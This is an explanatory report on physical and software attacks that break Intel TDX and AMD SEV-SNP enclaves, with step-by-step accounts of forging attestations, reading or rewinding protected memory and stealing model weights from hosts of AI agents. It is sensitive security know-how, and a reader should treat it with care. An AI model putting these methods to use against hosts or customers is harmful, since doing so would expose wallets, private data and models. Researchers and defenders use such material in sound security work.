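Police who seize an ordinary server can copy its disk, and its memory too if the machine is still running. Encrypted disks were an obstacle to inspection even before enclaves. Google Cloud's scanner, for instance, cannot read a disk on an ordinary virtual machine if the customer supplies or manages the encryption key. But while an ordinary machine is running, its memory contains the key to the disk, and the host can extract it.

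A copy of a confidential virtual machine's memory is no use to the police. With TDX, the key to that memory is temporary and stays in the processor, so unplugging the server makes the memory permanently unreadable. Leaving the server on preserves the memory but lets the agent continue its work or erase its files. The police could cut the network and leave the power on, but they would still have to break the enclave to read the memory.

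The disk may still be recoverable. If a court could compel the person who controls a dstack application's approved list, that person could presumably add an inspection program, which would receive the disk key and open the files. This would not work if the agent controls its own list, or if the deployer is anonymous or abroad.

Otherwise, investigators have to rely on records from outside the machine. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommended that providers keep such records, much as banks and telephone companies do, so that investigators can attribute an incident afterward. A conventional cloud company might have a customer's name, address and payment card, but a host on a permissionless network may have only a wallet address and whatever network logs it chose to keep. The public ledger does preserve the payments and, for dstack, the history of the approved list.

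These records might lead the police to a fraudster, but they would not show which pensioners had replied or what passwords they had given. On an ordinary server, the police could find this information on the disk and warn the pensioners before anyone emptied their accounts.

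## TEE.fail and DDRop: reading and rewinding protected memory with a cheap circuit

Reading a sealed agent's memory requires breaking the enclave first, and two recent attacks let the machine's owner do that cheaply. Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix published TEE.fail on October 28, 2025. It recovers secret keys by recording the traffic between the processor and the memory. DDRop, which another group published in September 2026, stops selected data from reaching the memory, so the processor keeps using old values. Both work on DDR5, the type of memory in current servers, and so affect the TDX and SEV-SNP machines that clouds and open networks rent out.

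Both attacks need a memory interposer, and fitting one means removing a memory module. On an ordinary server, that requires switching the machine off, which makes a TDX machine's memory unreadable. Police who seize a running server would therefore be too late to use either attack on what is already in its memory. A host can avoid this problem by fitting the interposer before the agent arrives.

### From the memory wires to Intel's signature

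TEE.fail comes from the group behind WireTap and exploits the same weakness, deterministic encryption. WireTap worked only on third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory. According to Intel, TEE.fail extends the method to the fourth and fifth generations and to the Xeon 6, the processors customers use to run TDX. The equipment still cost less than $1,000, and Chuang and colleagues think a hobbyist could assemble it.

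The attack has four stages:

1. The researchers get the right data onto the right wires. Intel's processors switch on SGX and TDX only with at least eight memory modules, which on DDR5 means 16 separate channels, and the interposer can watch one channel. But the host controls the operating system outside the enclave. The researchers worked out which addresses belong to which module, then had the operating system put the memory that interested them on the module they were watching. They also kept emptying the processor's cache, so that the data had to travel over the wires, and paused the enclave repeatedly to keep it in step with their recorder.
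2. They read a signature as the enclave computes it. WireTap's method of matching ciphertexts against a dictionary works here too, and a single signature again gave them the signing key.
3. They aim this at the top of the machine's chain of certificates. SGX and TDX both depend on one small Intel program, the Provisioning Certification Enclave. Its key certifies the machine's attestation key, so the researchers could use it to certify an attestation key that they had made up themselves.
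4. With the made-up key they sign a report for any program on any computer, including a computer with no enclave at all.

The machine whose key was extracted had every available update. Intel's verification system rated it "UpToDate", the highest level of trust, and gave the forgeries the same rating. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the essay by a Ritual employee, reports that one forged TDX attestation passed even though its measurements were nonsensical. A customer who compared those measurements with the expected values would have rejected them, but the forger could just as easily have copied the expected values. A forgery also passed on a test network where smart contracts from the Automata project check Intel's attestations.

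The essay says the attack takes about 15 minutes, while a description that Schneier quotes calls it a "three-minute attack". They may be timing different parts of the work. The same description says the attacker also has to compromise the operating system's kernel. This would hinder a data-center technician who can open the server but doesn't have an administrator's password, but not a host on a permissionless network, who installed the operating system.

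### A borrowed graphics card and other demonstrations

The operators of BuilderNet, the researchers' first target, use TDX machines to assemble Ethereum blocks. The network processes millions of dollars each month. Traders want to keep their orders secret until the block is final. An operator who could read them might buy just before a large purchase and sell at the higher price it causes, which is called frontrunning. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and frontrun its users without detection.

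They ran this test on an instance that was not in live use. BuilderNet admitted only approved operators, who had to use approved clouds, so a forged attestation alone would not have let a stranger join. The result matters more for an open version of such a network, where attestation would replace approval.

The attack on dstack, the software behind Phala Cloud, is closer to the case of a rented AI agent. A forged attestation passes two of the three checks made by dstack's key service, those on Intel's signature and the compose hash. The third, on the machine's identity, helps only if the deployer has restricted the application to particular machines. Chuang and colleagues conclude that they can break TDX's guarantees for every application that relies on dstack.

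The researchers also defeated the check on the graphics processor without breaking the GPU itself. A confidential Nvidia GPU signs its own attestation, which shows that a genuine chip is running in confidential mode somewhere, but the customer also needs to know that this GPU is the one doing their work. Normally the software in the confidential virtual machine ensures this by checking the GPU and setting up the encrypted connection to it. But a host that can forge the TDX attestation can run any software it likes in its place. The researchers took an Nvidia attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own.

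Two dstack applications accepted the borrowed attestation. One hosted Jupyter notebooks, documents that mix text with runnable code, and the other was a front end for a language model. Both passed Nvidia's check while running without protection. A person chatting with such a model would see proof of a sealed processor and GPU, but the host could read every prompt and change every answer.

To test whether better protection for Intel's signing enclaves would solve the problem, Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret Network without targeting those enclaves. Each validator's enclave on the network has its own private key, which it uses to receive the shared master key. The researchers recovered one node's private key directly from its memory traffic and used it to obtain the master key, without forging any attestations.

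Secret Labs told users that no data or funds were at risk. However, the list of approved machines adopted after WireTap does not stop a validator from recording the memory of its own server.

### What AMD's hidden ciphertext leaves visible

AMD's SEV-SNP also encrypts memory deterministically. Researchers had shown some years earlier that a hypervisor could learn secrets by watching the ciphertext change, with no extra hardware. AMD responded with ciphertext hiding, which prevents the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted contents of a customer's memory. AMD's Zen 5 server processors support it.

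Ciphertext hiding works inside the processor, but the interposer sits on the wires outside it. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside an SEV-SNP machine with the feature switched on.

OpenSSL's code for these signatures is "constant-time", meaning it performs the same steps and accesses the same memory addresses whatever the secret is. This is the usual defense against a host who measures timing or tracks memory pages. It fails here because the values the program writes still depend on the secret, and deterministic encryption gives different values different ciphertexts.

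The experiment on AMD took a key that belonged to a program in the protected machine. It did not take the key that signs AMD's attestations, which a separate security processor on the chip uses. This distinction makes little difference to the safety of a customer's data. An agent that keeps a cryptocurrency wallet, for example, signs its payments with the same type of key as the stolen one.

### Memory that is valid but out of date

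DDRop lets an attacker change what the processor reads from memory, rather than only listen to the memory wires. The attack requires no decryption. It exploits the lack of *freshness*, the guarantee that the data in memory is the latest version the processor wrote there.

Suppose an agent may spend up to 100 coins a day, and its owner lowers the limit to zero. The program writes the new limit to the same address as the old one, but the interposer blocks the write. The old ciphertext stays in memory and is still valid for that address and key, so when the program next checks its limit, the processor decrypts the ciphertext and returns 100.

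DDRop rewinds the working memory of a running program and can target a single write, unlike a rollback of saved files.

A checksum stored beside the data would not reveal the change, because the dropped write leaves both the old data and its matching checksum in place. To detect it, the processor would have to keep its own record of which version is current. SGX on personal computers had such a record. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) explain in *DDRop* that TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX lack one.

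A DDR5 module checks each command for transmission errors, discards any faulty command and alerts the processor. To drop a write, the interposer deliberately causes an error and suppresses the alert, so the module discards the command and the processor continues as if the write had succeeded.

Earlier attackers could not tamper with DDR5 in this way. Battering RAM, a 2025 attack on DDR4 by some of the same people, used an interposer that changed addresses to silently redirect protected memory to locations the attacker controlled (The Hacker News, 2025). DDR5's new command format makes this impractical. SecurityWeek reported at the time that the Battering RAM researchers still expected somebody to build a more advanced device for DDR5, because the underlying flaw remained, and some of them did so about a year later.

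### How DDRop opens a TDX machine

Every virtual machine relies on page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory. Whoever controls a machine's page tables decides what memory it can reach. TDX therefore takes that control away from the hypervisor. It keeps the tables encrypted and lets only Intel's firmware, the TDX module, change them.

When a virtual machine needs another page table, the module first fills a page with empty entries. The attacker launches their own virtual machine, gets suitable data into that page beforehand, and drops the module's writes. The page then keeps the attacker's data, which the processor decrypts and treats as genuine entries. The attacker's virtual machine can then read and write any physical address in the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues say this step works every time, and it doesn't require a bug in the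 victim's software.

Each virtual machine has its own key, so reaching another customer's memory does not decrypt it. The researchers got around this with TDX's debug mode, which lets a hypervisor read a virtual machine's memory in plain text. Developers use this mode for testing, and TDX does not allow it for machines in production. A single bit in the virtual machine's control data turns the mode on or off.

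The attacker's virtual machine overwrites the part of the victim's control data that holds this bit. The new data is encrypted under the wrong key, so it decrypts to random noise, and the bit is on half the time. If attempts are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is less than one in a thousand. Once the bit is on, the hypervisor copies the victim's memory through the official debug interface. The attacker then restores the original ciphertext, which the processor accepts because it cannot detect that the data is old. The victim keeps running, and its attestation does not change.

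A host could use this attack on a single suspicious agent, but it would work just as well on a clinic's patient records. Singling out one target was impossible on Secret Network, where one key decrypted everything.

The other demonstration targets customers who have not yet sent their data. The host starts a virtual machine that contains a back door. The virtual machine's control data is encrypted with the virtual machine's own key, so the host can use the corrupted page tables to write to it in plain text. The host then replaces the launch measurement with that of a legitimate program. When a customer asks for an attestation, the TDX module reports the false measurement and the physical machine signs it as usual.

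On dstack, the separate registers that record later launch stages would probably not expose the fraud, because a rogue first component could enter the expected hashes and load something else.

TDX has an optional setting, called cryptographic integrity, that protects memory more strongly than the default by adding a keyed checksum. It blocks the debug attack because the processor detects data written under another machine's key, but it does not prevent a host from forging the measurement of its own virtual machine. On a server with this setting, a host using the published attack cannot read an agent that is already running, but can still trick a deployer into sending a wallet key to a false copy.

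DDRop can also drop writes to AMD SEV-SNP machines and interfere with what they compute, but De Meulemeester and colleagues report forged attestations only for Intel TDX.

### Listening and tampering compared

According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers say their interposer is the first to tamper with DDR5 memory and their attack is the first to break the integrity of a fully updated TDX system.

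| | TEE.fail | DDRop |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on memory traffic | Records it | Drops selected writes |
| Memory speed | The attacker has to slow it down | Full DDR5 speed |
| Equipment | Bulky, mostly secondhand | One small board and its controller |
| Cost | Under $1,000 | About $159 in parts, without design work or assembly |
| Result on Intel | A certification key that makes forged attestations possible on any computer | Plain-text copies of a victim's memory; a genuine machine that reports a false measurement |
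| Result on AMD | Signing keys from a program in a protected machine | Interference with protected machines |

Slowing the memory could reveal an attack, because a data center that monitors its servers could look for a machine whose memory has suddenly become slower. DDRop does not cause this slowdown.

A key stolen with TEE.fail can be used anywhere, so one compromised server is enough to forge reports for any number of ordinary computers. If Intel learns of the theft, it can revoke the key's certificate, and anyone who checks for revocation will then reject the forgeries. With DDRop, the host needs an interposer in each server that will give false reports. But no key leaks, so there is no stolen key to revoke, and the certificate belongs to a real machine in its expected location.

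### Why no update will repair it

The researchers told Intel about TEE.fail in April 2025, Nvidia in June and AMD in August, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel also kept physical attacks out of scope.

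Intel and AMD also knew about DDRop before publication, and the same exclusions cover it. AMD had already applied its exclusion to an earlier attack by some of the same researchers. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* acknowledges that a privileged attacker with access to the motherboard might compromise the confidentiality and integrity of a protected machine, and again offers no fix.

Intel cannot fully fix this weakness in existing processors, so they will remain vulnerable for as long as they are in use. Chipmakers correct many flaws by updating microcode, a layer of low-level instructions that they can change after sale. But the memory encryption engine is a circuit, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode cannot change it.

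This also undermines the rating that customers rely on. When Intel fixes an ordinary flaw, machines without the fix lose their "UpToDate" status, and a careful deployer can refuse them. Here there is no fix to install, so deployers cannot use the rating to tell safe machines from unsafe ones. The Ritual employee's essay adds that TEE.fail has no CVE number, the identifier companies normally use to track a vulnerability.

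A new design would need a separate defense against each attack. Mixing a fresh random value into every encryption would defeat TEE.fail by stopping ciphertexts from repeating. DDRop would still work, because an old ciphertext stored with its old random value still decrypts correctly. To stop DDRop, the processor needs a protected record of the latest version of every block.

Storing and checking such records takes memory and time. Chuang and colleagues say Intel adopted the present design because it wanted to encrypt up to a terabyte of memory, rather than 512 megabytes. If each 64-byte block needed an 8-byte counter, a terabyte of memory would need 128 gigabytes of counters, which the processor would also have to protect and check. The researchers regard securing such large memories as an open research problem.

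In the meantime, developers could have their programs store a new random number with each sensitive value, so that its ciphertext hardly ever repeats. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the TEE.fail researchers recommend software countermeasures of this type but expect them to be expensive. These countermeasures would have to cover every secret a program handles, including those in third-party libraries. They also wouldn't stop DDRop's attack on TDX, which goes through Intel's firmware rather than the customer's program.

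### The argument from guarded data centers

In excluding these attacks, the chipmakers assume that someone else keeps attackers away from the hardware, as large cloud providers do. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Google's data centers as having armed guards, biometric locks, constant surveillance and six layers of access control. To use TEE.fail there, an attacker would have to bring in the equipment, attach it to a live system and get the data out. Several people would probably know about the attack, and one of them might reveal it.

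The essay also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google until 2025. She thinks it was a mistake to try to free customers from having to trust the host. In her view, the technology exists to make it too expensive for anyone to force a cloud company to disclose its customers' data. The company has no reason to steal the data, since a single whistleblower could destroy a business worth billions.

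This is a good argument for a bank that rents from Google, but it is weaker when the attacker has a reason to be in the building. SecurityWeek's report on Battering RAM mentions rogue cloud employees, technicians and law enforcement, as well as tampering with memory modules during manufacturing or shipping. DDRop has since made an insider's task easier, because the board takes minutes to install and after that one visit the attacker can do the rest in software.

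A government may not need an interposer. In 2023, the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the company to tell its customer. The essay's author expects that a cloud company under legal compulsion could also capture data entering or leaving an enclave, or tamper with the firmware.

Daniel Genkin, who worked on both WireTap and TEE.fail, pointed out in an interview carried by Wombatech (2025) that guards also don't help customers who cannot verify where a server is. The argument mostly fails on a permissionless network, because the host owns the hardware and can take as long as necessary. Chutes' independent miners have the type of server that TEE.fail attacked, with TDX and confidential Nvidia GPUs. Phala Cloud's machines are in commercial data centers, which should keep strangers out, but the people who run those centers can open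 the servers. When TEE.fail appeared, The Hacker News reported that there was no evidence anyone had used it in a real attack, though such a theft would leave few traces.

Adding more hosts has opposite effects on the two things an enclave is meant to provide, as the Ritual employee's essay explains. If many hosts run the same program, one honest host can reveal that another has changed the result. But if they all hold the same secret, one dishonest host is enough to leak it. If each host has an independent probability *p* of breaking its enclave, the probability that at least one of *n* hosts does so is

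1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each validator has a 1% chance of leaking the key they all share, a network of 27 validators, the number Secret Network had in 2026, has a 24% chance of a leak. With 100 validators, the chance is 63%.

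## Mior and SKYFALL: breaking an enclave with software alone

Mior and SKYFALL are software attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP, so a host can carry them out without opening the server, as it would have to do to use an interposer. Both need control of the hypervisor, which every host has. Mior also needs control of the BIOS, the software that starts a server before the hypervisor loads. Researchers at ETH Zurich developed Mior, and a team from ETH Zurich and Google developed SKYFALL. Mior's web page is dated September 4, 2026, but according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), both attacks became public in the second week of November.

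### A protection table left partly blank

Encryption alone would not fully protect a virtual machine from its host, because a hypervisor that cannot read a page of memory might still overwrite it. AMD therefore uses a Reverse Map Table, which records each page's owner and what that owner may do with it. The processor blocks any access the table forbids. The table is stored in the server's memory too, so one of its own entries protects it.

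AMD's security processor, which also signs attestations, fills in this table while the server starts. The processor's writes travel over the Infinity Fabric, the network inside the chip that connects processors, memory and devices. The network's settings determine where data for each address goes, and a normal BIOS locks them. The researchers changed the BIOS to leave the settings unlocked, then diverted the security processor's writes to a graphics card they controlled.

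The researchers used a graphics card because it could return the values written to it, and they believe the security processor reads those values back to check them. The server started without an error, but part of the real table was still blank, including the entry that protects the table itself. The hypervisor could then rewrite the protections.

In one test, the researchers switched on debugging for a confidential virtual machine that had it disabled, then used the security processor's debug commands to read and change the machine's memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, they copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, whose attestation reports then described the harmless program. DDRop achieved much the same on Intel's TDX, but with a circuit board in the server. AMD's ciphertext hiding was on in both tests but did not help, because the security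 processor, not the hypervisor, read the memory.

*Mior* (2026) calls the attack software-only. It needs a device such as a graphics card, but a host that rents out GPU servers already has one. The attack also requires changing the BIOS, which is a bigger obstacle. The researchers tested only one processor, from the Zen 5 generation. They think Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may also be vulnerable, but they had no setup that let them change the BIOS on those. Some hosts would presumably have the same difficulty. But AMD's threat model treats the BIOS as untrusted, so SEV-SNP is supposed to remain secure even if the host changes it.

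### Other attacks on the security processor

Some of the same researchers had already attacked SEV-SNP in several other ways. *RMPocalypse* (2025) corrupted the same table on every generation of AMD processor that supports SEV-SNP. *Fabricked* (2026) misrouted the security processor's writes so they never reached the table. A malicious BIOS could skip the two calls that lock the network's settings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. In *BREAKFAST* (2026), Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde made the security processor write values of their choice to devices inside the chip.

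*Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that makes the security processor use outdated data. A processor core often keeps the newest version of some data in its cache before writing it to memory, so the security processor normally checks the caches for newer versions. The attack uses a setting that turns this check off. Schlüter and Shinde could then forge a virtual machine's control data and switch on debugging. The attack needs only hypervisor privileges, and it worked every time.

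AMD's fix for Fabricked did not stop Mior, which has a separate cause, so a host who loses one way of misleading the security processor may find another. Staleus does not affect TDX, because TDX does not depend on a separate security processor. Mior does not affect Phala Cloud and Chutes, which run on TDX, but flaws in Intel's own software still could.

### SKYFALL: secrets left in the cache

SKYFALL exploits a shortcut AMD processors use to search their fastest cache. An address narrows the search to a small group of slots, any of which might hold the data. Checking them all would take time, so the processor predicts the right slot from a short hash of the address and checks the full address afterward.

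When two addresses have the same short hash, an attacker who requests data at one may briefly cause the processor to use data from the other. The processor discards the result when the full check fails, but by then the data has affected how long other instructions take, which the attacker can measure. Researchers disclosed the first flaws of this kind, called Transient Scheduler Attacks, in July 2025.

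The earlier attacks used short hashes of virtual addresses, which are the addresses that programs use. *SKYFALL* shows that the processor also computes these hashes for physical addresses, including those of data that no program is supposed to reach. An attacker can choose a virtual address whose hash matches that of one of these physical addresses.

The secret also has to be in the cache at the right moment. Whenever a hypervisor gives a virtual machine a turn on a processor core, the processor loads the saved contents of the machine's registers, the small stores that hold the values a program is working on. If the hypervisor deliberately makes this start fail, the processor skips the usual cleanup and leaves the part of the data it has already loaded in the cache.

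The researchers recovered register values and a disk-encryption key from a test machine. To make the key easier to recover, they changed the machine's kernel so that it paused while the key was in the registers. A real host could not change a customer's kernel without changing the measurement, but the researchers say it could use a known tool, SEV-Step, to advance the machine in small steps until the key appears. SKYFALL can also read a virtual machine's ordinary memory, but with much tighter limits.

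These limits matter less if the host is stealing a key than if it is stealing a large file. An agent's host already has the encrypted disk, so with a key of a few dozen bytes it could decrypt everything the agent has saved there. The host would not need to prepare the server before the agent arrived, as it would with an interposer or with Mior, which corrupts the table during start-up.

### How a fix reaches a host

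AMD plans no fix for attacks on the memory wires, but it accepted Staleus as a flaw in its product and has issued fixes for Mior and SKYFALL. These fixes pass through several companies before they protect anyone:

1. Researchers report the flaw privately. Schlüter and Shinde told AMD about Staleus in September 2025 and published it at a conference in August 2026.
2. The chipmaker writes a fix. AMD's firmware for Mior and microcode for SKYFALL are both dated August 12, 2026.
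3. Server makers receive a package to build into their own updates. AMD planned to deliver this in November for SKYFALL and in December for Mior.
4. The host installs the server maker's BIOS update. AMD (2026) sent customers to their server's manufacturer in the same way for a group of flaws it announced in May.
5. Deployers raise the minimum version they accept, and their computers refuse older machines.

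The last step is possible because an attestation includes the version numbers of the firmware and microcode. AMD's chips also derive the attestation key partly from those numbers, so a host that reinstalls old firmware cannot sign as if it were running the new version. Mior falsifies the measurement, but the security processor still supplies the version numbers. A deployer who requires the patched version should therefore be able to detect an unpatched host before sending it a wallet key.

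The timing can make this impractical. A deployer who demanded the Mior fix in mid-November may have found hardly any AMD machines that had it, because server makers were still waiting for their package. A network also has a reason to wait, since it loses hosts whenever it raises its minimum version. Secret Network took until November 2022 to remove machines with a flaw that researchers had published in August.

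A version number also reflects only the flaws the chipmaker knows about. AMD originally said its Zen 5 processors were not vulnerable to the Transient Scheduler Attacks of 2025. It has since corrected this and disclosed another flaw of the same type, according to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026). Until the correction, a deployer who checked every version number would have had no reason to refuse those machines.

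Google Cloud had protected its hosts against these flaws by November 12, but customers still had to install a fix in their own operating systems. They also had to fully stop and start their virtual machines, because a reboot was not enough. Microcode had been available since September 23, but Debian, a widely used version of Linux, had fixed the new flaw only in its unstable branch.

Updates inside the virtual machine are especially awkward for a sealed agent. A new operating system changes the measurement, so on dstack the contract's owner has to approve the new version first. An agent that controls its own contract would have to recognize that it needed the update and approve it, or rely on a rule someone had written in advance.

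Some leaks have to be fixed in the customer's program rather than in the hardware. Flashbots' *T-time attack analysis* describes a malicious host that extracts secrets by measuring the time between page faults. The maintainers of the vulnerable libraries issued fixes, and Flashbots committed to checking that its own code handles secrets in constant time. The processor's version numbers do not show whether an agent uses a fixed library, so a deployer can find out only by examining the code behind the attestation measurement.

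An attestation also describes a machine at only one moment. Cloud companies sometimes move a running virtual machine to another server, which may have older firmware. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) proposes changes that would let outsiders detect a move to a vulnerable platform. Even without a move, a machine that was fully patched when it received a wallet key may be out of date a month later while still holding the key. A deployer can request new attestations regularly and transfer the money if the machine is out of date, but this only helps if the host has not already taken the key.

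### Intel's updates of August 2026

On August 11, Intel (2026) announced three flaws in the TDX module, which it rated high in severity as a group. One could let an attacker gain privileges, another could expose data, and the third could stop the system from working. Exploiting each one required a privileged user and a complex attack. Intel employees had found the flaws, and updates were available when Intel announced them.

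Intel (2026) also fixed its verification library, which customers use to check attestations. Versions 1.14 to 1.23 could omit information that a customer needed to judge a platform's security, so deployers had to update their own copies before they could rely on the library to identify outdated hosts.

Flashbots' *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026) shows how one experienced operator handled that day's announcements. Of the four advisories it listed, two concerned software that Flashbots does not use. The other two concerned the TDX module and microcode, and Flashbots had installed the fixes on all affected systems before Intel published them. The update added that BuilderNet's hosts would get the updates "shortly".

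Flashbots did not consider that delay dangerous, because BuilderNet has no untrusted privileged users. This is reasonable for a network that approves its operators, but it relies on trusting them, which an enclave is supposed to make unnecessary. The same reasoning does not apply to a permissionless network, where the host is an untrusted privileged user.

The Flashbots notice also omits the advisory about the three module flaws. It gives 1.5.25 as the module version on the company's patched systems, but Intel lists versions up to 1.5.28 as affected on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons, so by that list the systems needed another update. If a specialist company can overlook an advisory, a hobbyist with one rented server is even more likely to. Swidowski and colleagues concluded from their review of TDX that confidential computing needs repeated hardening and other security measures around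 it.

### A genuine attestation from the wrong machine

Up-to-date hardware does not help if the customer's data goes to a different computer. Most encrypted internet connections use a protocol called TLS, in which the two sides first exchange messages to agree on a session key. In *attested TLS*, the server sends an attestation during this exchange so the client can confirm it is connecting to a genuine enclave.

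Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a team that analyzed this method with ProVerif, a program that searches protocols for attacks. They examined seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented a relay. An attacker can forward the client's request for proof to a genuine enclave and return its valid answer, while the client encrypts its data for another machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the problem affects Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems. A working group at the IETF, which sets internet standards, is now using formal verification in its work on the protocol.

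Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, replies that the flaw is in the protocol, not the hardware. The enclave produces its attestation before the session key exists, so the attestation cannot authenticate that key. Sardar likewise recommends attesting after the exchange is complete. Van Lare prefers to check each enclave first, give a shared secret only to those that pass, and use it to set up the connection. A machine that only relayed another machine's attestation would not have the secret.

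Van Lare is a vice president at Anjuna, which sells software that works this way, but his diagnosis fits the research, which assumed that the hardware was sound. The deployer who encrypts a wallet key with the public key named in an attestation has similar protection. But Van Lare overstates the security of SEV-SNP enclaves when he says that they still isolate and protect data as claimed. His article appeared in the same month as the Staleus paper. A host that can forge a measurement would pass his initial check and receive the shared secret, which it might then use to connect to every other enclave in the group.

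### Before anyone knows

Staleus also shows how long a flaw can go unreported. Schlüter and Shinde confirmed it on two processors, one of which went on sale in November 2022, nearly three years before they told AMD. During that time, any host that had administrator rights and knew of the flaw could have used it without touching the hardware or running code inside the customer's virtual machine. A careful deployer can refuse a host that has not installed a fix, but no fix existed then.

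## What a host that breaks an enclave can steal, and what it can report

A host who breaks an enclave finds several kinds of property inside, which differ in size and in what the owner can do after a theft. The table assumes an agent running its own model of about 7 billion parameters. *GPUBreach* (2026), a study of attacks on graphics memory, puts the weights of such models at about 16 gigabytes. The other sizes are rough estimates.

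| What the agent holds | Size | Can the owner undo the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet key | 32 bytes | Rarely |
| Passwords and access tokens | Under a kilobyte | Usually, if somebody can still reset them |
| Instructions, messages and saved memory | Kilobytes to gigabytes | No |
| Private changes to a public model | Tens or hundreds of megabytes | No |
| Weights of a private model | About 16 gigabytes | No |

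### Keys and passwords

A wallet key is the easiest of these to steal because it is so short. The thief can then sign payments from any computer. No bank can recall the money, and the receiving wallet has no name attached. Allen and colleagues list irreversible payments and accounts without identification among the characteristic features of cryptocurrency. Circle or Tether might freeze stolen stablecoins, but only if somebody notices the theft before the thief exchanges them.

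The agent cannot cancel a stolen key. With an ordinary Ethereum account, it can only move the money to a new wallet, and a host that is still reading its memory will get the new key too. A stolen key keeps working, so the thief can also wait in case the wallet holds more later.

Passwords are usually easier to replace, because the company that runs the account can reset them. But TEE_HEE's program, by design, removed every way of recovering its X account. A host who read the new password from memory could have changed it and locked out both the agent and its makers. Only X or the email provider could then have returned the account.

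### How weights reach the graphics processor

According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a model's weights usually move from main memory to the GPU's own memory when the service starts, and stay there while it runs. The GPU reads them for every piece of text it generates but never changes them. In a confidential virtual machine, the weights file is normally stored on an encrypted disk.

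A memory interposer cannot reach weights in a data-center GPU's memory, because the memory chips are sealed in the same package as the GPU rather than on a removable module. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, explain that an attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside, with a high chance of destroying the chip. Nvidia's threat model excludes such attacks.

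The weights inside the package are probably unencrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that Nvidia's B100, a Blackwell GPU, encrypts its memory. But Jain and colleagues, writing later about both Hopper and Blackwell, say that the hardware only controls who may read the memory, since encryption would slow every access. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) fits their account better, because it describes the links between Blackwell chips as encrypted but GPU memory only as protected.

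A host seldom needs to reach that memory, because the weights pass through the confidential virtual machine first. Gu and colleagues warn that compromising this virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. The virtual machine's driver and the GPU agree on a master secret, from which they derive the keys that encrypt all the data they exchange. A host who copied the virtual machine's memory with DDRop could presumably find that secret and decrypt recorded traffic carrying the weights to the GPU.

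An even simpler way to steal a private model is to forge an attestation. The model's owner sends the weights, or the key that decrypts them, only after checking the attestations of the processor and the GPU. The TEE.fail researchers passed both checks and left the applications "running in the clear", as quoted in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. An owner who trusted the forged attestations would send the complete model to an unprotected computer. Sending 16 gigabytes of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about two minutes.

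Jain and colleagues propose a defense, CloakLM, that shuffles a model's layers and scatters its weights around GPU memory so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. They aim to make theft harder and do not claim to prevent it. CloakLM also doesn't protect against someone who controls the software that serves the model, as a host with a forged attestation does.

An agent that runs an unmodified public model has no secret weights, since anyone can download them. Many developers adapt a public model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. For a square table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, LoRA might add two strips of 4,096 by 16, or 131,072 new numbers beside 16.8 million old ones, which is under 1%. *Kraken* (2026) points out that a thief needs only the new weights. It also shows, as a proof of concept, that a consumer GPU running a language model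 leaks electromagnetic signals that can be detected at a distance.

### Learning weights without decrypting them

Researchers have also extracted models from enclaves without breaking the encryption. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) exploited the deterministic encryption of AMD's SEV. A running model repeatedly writes intermediate results to the same memory addresses, so a host that can see the ciphertext can tell whether two consecutive writes to one address were identical. The researchers recorded a 1 for a match and a 0 for a change. They then trained a neural network, on recordings from their own models, to turn such a string of bits into weights for a substitute model.

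The substitute does the same job as the victim model but has different weights. Yuan and colleagues generated more than 8,000 sets of substitute weights. On tasks with two possible answers, where guessing is right half the time, the substitutes were right 77% to 97% of the time. On chest X-rays, a victim model of a common type scored 90% to 95% and its substitutes scored 86% to 89%. The attacker needed to observe only one run and didn't need X-rays of the diseases the victim had learned to recognize.

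These were mostly small image models, and the researchers simulated the recordings for many of them because their tool did not work with AMD's latest firmware. For the largest type, they recovered only the layers inside the enclave and treated the rest as public. Park, Kong and colleagues (2026) add in *DNN Latency Sequencing* that a microcode patch can block the method on AMD, and that software on an Intel machine cannot read the ciphertext.

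TEE.fail has since made it cheap to read ciphertext from the memory bus on both. Its interposer reads only one memory channel, but HyperTheft still worked when the recordings missed 63 of every 64 writes. But HyperTheft did not test an interposer, and a confidential GPU keeps most of a model's intermediate results inside the GPU's package.

Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, recovered weights from a small neural network in an SGX enclave. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and passes the sum to a function such as the exponential. The code for that function takes different paths for different ranges of numbers. A host that interrupts the enclave after every instruction can see which path the code took, and can adjust the network's input until the path changes.

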